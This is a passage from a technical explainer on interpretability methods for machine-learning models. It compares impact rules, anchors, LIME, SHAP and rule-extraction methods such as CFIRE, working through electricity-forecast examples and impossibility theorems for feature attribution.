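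Their success depends on a link between rules and counterfactuals. If changing certain features reverses the prediction, a rule without exceptions must include at least one of those features. Otherwise the changed input would still meet the rule but get the opposite prediction. In the heating example, changing either the heating or the weather alone turns a forecast of 20 into 0, so the rule needs a condition on each. An analyst can repair a rule in the same way, by finding an exception and adding a condition on one of the features that changed.

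### Rules for a language model's features

Rules can also describe what happens inside a language model. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) studies the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. These heads combine information from different positions in a text. The paper divides each head's output into features, each active for some texts and inactive for others. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and guessing what they have in common.

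Friedman and colleagues instead used the model's weights to calculate how strongly one word draws attention to an earlier one, and how much the earlier word then raises the feature. They turned pairs that scored high on both into rules. One feature, for example, is active when "then" comes somewhere after "If". For most features, around 100 such rules described well when the feature was active, although the rules did less well in later layers.

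Some features also depend on a word being absent. One is active when "com" follows "://", as in a web address, unless "twitter" also appears. Reading the most activating texts wouldn't reveal this, because "twitter" is missing from them. To confirm the effect, Friedman and colleagues added such suppressing words to the start of texts, and the features became less active with each extra copy. They say in one place that over a quarter of first-layer features have such a word, and in another that over a third do. They also found a few features that depend on counts, including one that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

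The test of the rules was fairly easy because it compared the most activating texts with random inactive ones, which would rarely include a near miss such as a Twitter address. The explanation is also very long. With 2,048 features for each of the model's 144 heads, 100 rules per feature would come to about 29 million rules.

This method reduces each feature to active or inactive, and it isn't black-box. Impact rules could instead target the activation's strength, with conditions such as "'twitter' doesn't appear" or "'games' appears at least three times". The analyst would have to list these conditions herself, since the search can't generate them.

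### Matching the method to the question

Impact rules are the natural choice for a numeric output because the other methods need labels. They can also help with classifiers that return probabilities, since a condition may raise the probability of default from 10% to 40% without changing the predicted class.

An anchor is usually better for explaining a single classification if the analyst can query the model. If she has only a table of past decisions, she can use a globally consistent rule.

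Anyone who wants a guarantee has to decide which inputs it should cover. A globally consistent rule is certain to hold for past customers, and an anchor probably meets a minimum precision for new customers who resemble the samples. To test whether a rule holds for every possible input, the analyst has to search for exceptions, as Geng and colleagues did, but failing to find any doesn't prove there are none.

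Readers who want to change an outcome can use LORE for a decision and LIMREF for a forecast. The changes that either method suggests need testing on the model.

The analyst can also add an anchor's main statistic to an impact rule. She uses the outputs already on record to calculate the share of covered inputs whose forecasts are close to the customer's, for example within 2 kWh. For a customer with a forecast of 20 kWh, the share is 50% under "electric heating" and 100% under "electric heating and cold weather".

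## Choosing between impact rules and feature-importance scores

Even with this share, an impact rule doesn't show how much each feature adds to a customer's forecast. Feature-importance scores are meant to show this, for example +6 kWh for electric heating and −2 kWh for mild weather. LIME and SHAP are the two most popular methods for calculating such scores.

### LIME

LIME relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave almost like a simple one near a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a linear model to the black-box model's outputs around that input:

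1. Make variants of the input by removing or changing randomly chosen parts, such as words in a text.
2. Submit the variants to the model and record the outputs.
3. Give each variant the weight exp(−D² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ is a width that the analyst chooses.
4. Fit a linear model with a limited number of features, minimizing the weighted squared error.

LIME uses the coefficients of a linear model as its feature-importance scores. These scores can reveal a bad model that looks good in tests. For example, one classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on posts kept out of training, but LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts belonged to the atheism group. A search for impact rules could have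 found the same flaw, but only if its conditions included "contains 'Posting'".

Ribeiro and colleagues warn that LIME can't explain every prediction. Removing patches from an image won't show why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour is in every patch. If the model is highly nonlinear even near the input, no linear explanation may be faithful. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the variants of the input and showing the reader the result.

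### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP uses Shapley values, a 1953 method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as players and divides among them the gap between one prediction and a baseline, the model's mean output.

The calculation starts at the baseline and reveals the input's features one at a time. Each feature gets the change in the mean output that follows when its value becomes known. The change can depend on which features are already known, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

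φᵢ = sum over all groups S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

In this formula, n is the number of features, |S| is the number in group S, and v(S) is the mean output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. With two features there are two orders, so each has a weight of one half.

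Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of additive scores meets three requirements:

- The scores and the baseline add up to the prediction.
- A feature that is missing from the input gets a score of zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score doesn't fall.

Shapley values are that set of scores. LIME sets its weights by a rule of thumb, so its scores can violate the requirement about adding up, the requirement about changes to the model, or both.

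The exact calculation needs v(S) for every group of features. There are 1,024 groups for 10 features and more than a billion for 30, so programs usually use a sample of them. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, estimates the values with a weighted linear regression, as LIME does, but uses weights that lead to Shapley values. For 10 features, a group of one or nine features gets 70 times the weight of a group of five.

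### When the model combines features

Suppose a model returns 10 when x1 and x2 differ and 0 when they are equal. The analyst submits 1,000 inputs, spread evenly over the four combinations of x1 and x2, so the mean output is 5. She wants to explain why the model returns 10 for an input with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

Knowing either feature alone leaves the mean at 5, and knowing both raises it to 10. Whichever feature is learned second therefore gets the whole increase of 5. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 2.5. These scores don't show that the output depends on the combination of features.

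A second model, which returns 5 + 5 × x1 − 5 × x2, makes the problem clearer:

| x1 | x2 | Output of the first model | Output of the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

Both models have a mean of 5 and give Shapley values of 2.5 for each feature when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. But if the analyst changes both features, the first model still returns 10 and the second returns 0.

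In the first model, "x1 = 1" and "x2 = 0" each have a mean of 5 and an impact of 0. The rule "x1 = 1 and x2 = 0" covers 250 inputs with a mean of 10, so its impact is 250 × (10 − 5) = 1,250. The reader can see the combination directly in this rule. In the second model, the rule has the same mean and impact, but "x1 = 1" and "x2 = 0" also have an impact of 1,250 each. An analyst therefore needs to see the shorter rules as well to tell the models apart.

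LIME's scores for the first model depend on the chosen width. Suppose each of the four combinations appears equally often among the variants. The original input has weight 1, a variant with one changed feature has weight w, and the variant with both changed has weight w².

| w | LIME's score for each feature |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 |

A feature's score here is how much the linear model's output rises when that feature keeps the input's value. A wide setting makes both features look irrelevant, and a narrow one makes both look important. With w = 0.5, the black-box model returns 10 both for the original input and for the input with both features changed, but the linear model returns 7.8 for the first and 1.1 for the second. Reporting how well the linear model fits, as Ribeiro and colleagues recommend, would alert the reader to this mismatch.

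### When an effect is gradual

Scores work better when each feature has a constant effect that doesn't depend on the other features. Suppose a model returns 2a + b, where a and b are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the mean output is 1.5. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, so a gets 2 × (a − 0.5) and b gets b − 0.5.

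The rule "a above 2/3" covers about 300 of 900 inputs, with a mean output of 2.17 and an impact of 200. It applies equally to a = 0.68 and a = 0.99, while their Shapley values, 0.36 and 0.98, reflect the difference in the model's outputs. More cuts would make the rules more precise, but the reader would need many rules to learn what two coefficients already show.

Shapley values also account for the whole prediction. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the output is 1.4, and the scores of 0.2 and −0.3 add up to −0.1, which is the output's difference from the baseline of 1.5. (The scores add up only if the baseline is the mean output. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models instead gives the model's constant term as the baseline, which is 0 here.) Every input gets Shapley values, but a list with only the rules "a above 2/3" and "b above 2/3" would leave this input unexplained because it meets neither.

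The impacts of overlapping rules can't be added in the same way. In this example, "a above 2/3" has an impact of 200 and "b above 2/3" has an impact of 100, which add up to 300. But about 100 inputs meet both conditions, and their outputs are on average 1 above the overall mean, so the sum counts their excess of 100 twice. The 500 inputs that meet at least one condition have a combined excess of 200.

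An electricity customer who wants to see how much each feature contributed to a forecast is better off with Shapley values. An engineer looking for a group of households with unusual forecasts can read the group directly from an impact rule, whereas with Shapley values she would have to work it out from thousands of separate scores.

### One household explained both ways

Rajapaksha and Bergmeir fitted a linear regression to the same neighbourhood from which LIMREF produced its rules for the February forecast of 568.93 kWh. They describe it as comparable to LIME. These are its coefficients:

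| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Mean daily consumption | 28.4 |
| Highest daily consumption | 1.26 |
| Lowest daily consumption | −6.86 |
| Temperature | 24.14 |
| Month | −0.52 |

The paper doesn't state whether the features were rescaled, but the coefficients are probably in the original units. February has 28 days, so 1 kWh more each day adds 28 kWh to the month, which is close to the coefficient of 28.4.

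If so, they give much smaller estimates than LIMREF's rules. The rule for lowering consumption gave an estimated reduction of 216.6 kWh, and the only unmet condition the customer could control was lowering her highest daily consumption from 30.75 to 24.02 kWh. The linear model's estimate for that change is 6.73 × 1.26, or about 8 kWh. If her mean also fell by 0.34 kWh, as in the earlier calculation, the estimate would rise to about 18 kWh. The linear model's estimates are still associations, but they separate the effect of a lower peak from that of the lower consumption that tends to accompany it.

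Rajapaksha and Bergmeir consider the linear explanation arguably less informative than the rules. A linear model can also show what would raise or lower the forecast, though they say only LIMREF and the decision tree do this. According to the linear model's coefficients, the customer's forecast would fall by 50 kWh if she reduced her mean consumption by about 1.8 kWh a day and the other features stayed the same.

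Taken literally, the temperature coefficient adds 24 kWh for every extra degree. This is odd for a household in winter, but it may again reflect where the neighbouring homes are. A single coefficient for the month also implies the same change from each month to the next, so it can't represent a winter peak, while a rule could use "month = February" as a condition.

A positive coefficient also doesn't mean that a feature raised this particular forecast. Temperature would have raised it only if the household was warmer than the average in its neighbourhood, and the paper doesn't report whether it was. A feature's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the household's value minus the neighbourhood average, as in the Shapley formula for linear models.

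In the fidelity results, the linear regression reproduced the forecasts across all households more closely than LIMREF did. This makes sense if forecasts rise steadily with consumption, because a rule gives the same mean to every household it covers. For this dataset, then, rules are the better choice only if readers find thresholds and groups more useful.

### A feature the model ignores

SHAP comes in two versions, which differ in how they treat features that aren't yet known. The conditional version averages the model's predictions over inputs that share the known values, while the independent version keeps the known values and draws the rest as if they were unrelated to the known ones. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional version but use the independent one as a simplification.

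The difference matters for the earlier model that uses only x1, while x2 equals x1 in 90% of the inputs. For an input with both features at 1, the output is 10 and the calculation is as follows:

| | Independent version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean output with nothing known | 5 | 5 |
| Mean output with only x1 known | 10 | 10 |
| Mean output with only x2 known | 5 | 9 |
| Output with both known | 10 | 10 |
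| Shapley value of x1 | 5 | 3 |
| Shapley value of x2 | 0 | 2 |

The independent version correctly gives x2 no points. The conditional version gives it 2 of the 5 points, because knowing x2 helps predict the output even though the model never uses x2.

Impact rules behave like the conditional version. The rule "x2 = 1" has a mean of 9, as in the table, and its impact is the coverage times the rise from 5 to 9. If the analyst draws x1 and x2 separately before searching for rules, the mean under "x2 = 1" falls to 5 and the impact to 0. The rules then behave like the independent version, which also queries the model on unrealistic combinations.

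The independent version is better for finding out which inputs the model uses, while the conditional version and ordinary impact rules are better for describing which real inputs tend to get high outputs. An explanation that omits which version produced the scores can easily mislead, because a score of 2 for x2 is right for only one of these purposes.

### Disagreement between methods

Different methods often give different scores for the same prediction, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Rajapaksha and Bergmeir's averages over all households include an example, although the two researchers don't discuss it as one. The linear regression gave the lowest daily consumption the highest importance and the mean consumption the lowest. The decision tree, fitted to the same neighbourhoods, ranked the mean first and the lowest consumption fourth out of five. The units of the linear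 coefficients may explain some of this difference, since a feature that varies little can have a large coefficient but only a small effect on the prediction.

A single method can also give different explanations for the same prediction. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting LIME's explanations involves sources of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. The effect of the width w shows how much one setting can matter.

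Disagreement can also come from the models. When two features carry nearly the same information, one model may rely on x1 and another on x2, and both may predict equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of features can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change if a retrained model relies on the other feature, even if the forecasts hardly change. Impact rules stay stable in this case, but only because x1 and x2 get similar impacts whichever one the model uses.

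An analyst can at least test feature-importance scores. Bodria and colleagues describe a measure called faithfulness, for which the analyst removes the features one by one and calculates the correlation between their scores and the effect of each removal on the model's performance. A value near 1 means that the features with high scores matter most. If two methods disagree, the analyst can run this test on both, although this too means giving the model unusual inputs.

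### Impossibility results

A customer may want to know whether a change would raise or lower her forecast. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some common scores can fail completely at this. Their result applies to scoring methods with two properties. The scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline, and when the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

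Two models that use only temperature illustrate the argument. Suppose the four temperatures in the table are equally common.

| Temperature | Forecast of model A (kWh) | Forecast of model B (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 16 | 14 |
| 5 °C | 15 | 15 |
| 6 °C | 14 | 16 |
| 20 °C | 3 | 3 |

Both models have a mean forecast of 12 kWh, so temperature gets a score of +3 in both at 5 °C. But a slightly warmer day lowers model A's forecast and raises model B's. The score can't show the direction of this change, because it compares the forecast at 5 °C with the average forecast across all the temperatures, including 20 °C.

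The proof generalizes this example. For any two ways the output might respond to a feature near the input, a flexible enough class of models contains a model with each response, and we can adjust the models' outputs far from the input to make their scores identical. A procedure that uses only the score can't distinguish these two models, so its worst success rate on models with one response and its worst success rate on models with the other add up to at most 100%, the same total as tossing a coin.

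A score of zero is equally ambiguous. In the model 2a + b, the score for a is zero when a = 0.5, yet raising a still raises the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the survival measure. The theorem means this conclusion doesn't follow from the scores alone.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained neural networks. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. For 20 inputs per network, they raised or lowered one feature at a time by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then checked whether they could use the scores to predict the direction in which the output changed and to identify the features it was sensitive to.

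SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients were sometimes much better on tabular data, probably because they focus on the area near the input. On image data, every method was close to guessing.

Shapley values can still be useful despite these results. The theorem doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, and the scores do add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline. But they mislead readers who treat a breakdown of the prediction as a forecast of what a change would do. Impact rules can be misread in the same way. In the temperature example, the rule "temperature at 6 or below" covers three of the four temperatures, with a mean of 15 kWh and an impact of 9 in both models. Telling the models apart takes a narrower rule, such as "temperature at 4 or below", which has an impact of 4 in model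 A and 2 in model B.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs a regression model with misleading SHAP scores, so the problem isn't limited to classifiers. According to the paper, some researchers suggest having subject experts check the scores. That may catch an absurd explanation, but an expert on electricity can't tell from a plausible score whether it reflects how the model behaves.

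*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it proves a positive result for group scores. In the example where the output is 10 if x1 and x2 differ, a group score would give the pair the full 5 points instead of splitting them. A group score is therefore closer to a rule with two conditions, but it still doesn't show which values produce the high output.

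Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then querying the model repeatedly. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1%, and the output never changes faster than the feature. Their formula gives five random queries about a 92% chance of detecting such an effect. With 10 features that may act together, reaching 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. These take little time on a small model but considerable time on a slow one, and an analyst can reduce the number needed by using rules or scores to decide which features to test.

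### What readers can do with each explanation

A method can be faithful and still be hard to use, so tests with people also matter. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments with LIME, people without machine learning expertise could pick which of two classifiers would work better in the real world. They also greatly improved an untrustworthy text classifier by using the explanations to choose which features to change. Lundberg and Lee report studies in which SHAP agreed with human intuition better than several earlier methods did. Agreement with intuition is weaker evidence, because a model can behave in ways nobody would expect.

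In the study of 26 students described earlier, the students predicted the model's behaviour more precisely, and with less effort, from anchor rules than from the scores in LIME's linear explanations. A likely reason is that an anchor makes clear when it applies, whereas a reader can apply LIME's coefficients to any input, including inputs far from the one whose prediction they explain.

That result doesn't apply directly to impact rules, which give only an average. Rajapaksha and Bergmeir compared the readability of LIMREF and the linear regression by discussing one household themselves. A fair test would be to give customers either the rules or the coefficients and ask them to predict the model's forecast for an altered household.

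### Building rules from scores

The two kinds of explanation can also work together, with scores selecting the features and rules supplying the values. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, do this for classifiers. Their program handles each predicted class separately:

1. It calculates importance scores for every input in the class and keeps the features that make up more than 1% of the total.
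2. It finds sets of features that are important together for at least 1% of the inputs. From sets that occur in exactly the same inputs, it keeps only the largest.
3. For each set, it takes the inputs for which all those features are important and finds the smallest range of each feature that includes them.
4. If the resulting rule also covers too many inputs from other classes, a decision tree splits it into narrower rules.
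5. It repeatedly picks the rule that covers the most inputs not yet covered, until the chosen rules cover the class.

CFIRE can use any method that marks the important features. Müller and colleagues ran it with Kernel SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, then kept whichever set of rules best matched the model's labels. They tested it on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets.

To compare Anchors with CFIRE, they combined individual anchors into rules for the whole model. They scored both methods by F1, which here falls if the rules give wrong labels or leave inputs uncovered. With the same limit on the number of rules, CFIRE had the higher average F1 on 13 of the 14 datasets. When Anchors could use as many rules as it needed, it did better than CFIRE on eight datasets and worse on five, but used more than twice as many rules on average. On a loan dataset, for example, Anchors had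 an F1 of 0.89 with about 68 rules, while CFIRE had 0.86 with about 14.

CFIRE was also faster on nearly every dataset, even though it calculated three sets of scores. On a dataset of spam emails, CFIRE extracted the rules in about three minutes, while Anchors took more than two hours.

The experiment also measured how much the choice of scoring method matters. Müller and colleagues counted a model as explained if every class had a rule and the rules were more precise than chance. In their main results, CFIRE failed on 13 of the 700 models, although another passage gives 12. When limited to one scoring method, it failed on 95 models using Kernel SHAP, 50 using LIME and 26 using Integrated Gradients. A single method gave the best result on all four measures (F1, precision, coverage and number of rules) for only 120 of 696 models.

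The rules also changed with the scoring method. For one model that predicts whether people donate blood, the rule for donors based on LIME's scores combined a recent donation with the amount given in the past. The rule based on Integrated Gradients used only the amount, with a much higher threshold. Both sets of rules matched the model's labels about equally well. A reader who saw only one set would not know that rules using different features could explain the model about as well.

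*Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski, 2024) uses feature-importance scores to keep rules from relying on features that matter little to the model. An ordinary rule learner considers conditions on every feature and adds the one that improves the rule most. The paper's version also uses the black-box model's ranking of features by importance. This method can explain a whole model or a single prediction, but it too requires class labels.

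An analyst could try using feature-importance scores to narrow the search for impact rules. Suppose a model has 20 features with 12 conditions each. The 240 conditions form 28,680 pairs, but if she uses the scores to select five features, the remaining 60 conditions form only 1,770. The search takes less time, and if she calculates the scores on separate inputs, a correction for multiple testing can be less strict.

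She also has to average the absolute values of the scores. When the output depends on whether x1 and x2 differ, x1 has a score of 2.5 for half the inputs and −2.5 for the other half. The plain average is 0, so she would drop a feature that affects the output. Even an average of absolute values can hide a strong effect in a small group. If 20 of 10,000 households have heated pools that add 40 kWh to the forecast, the average absolute score for pools is only about 0.16 kWh. The shortlist should therefore also include any feature with a very high score for a few inputs, or the search will never find the rule about pools.
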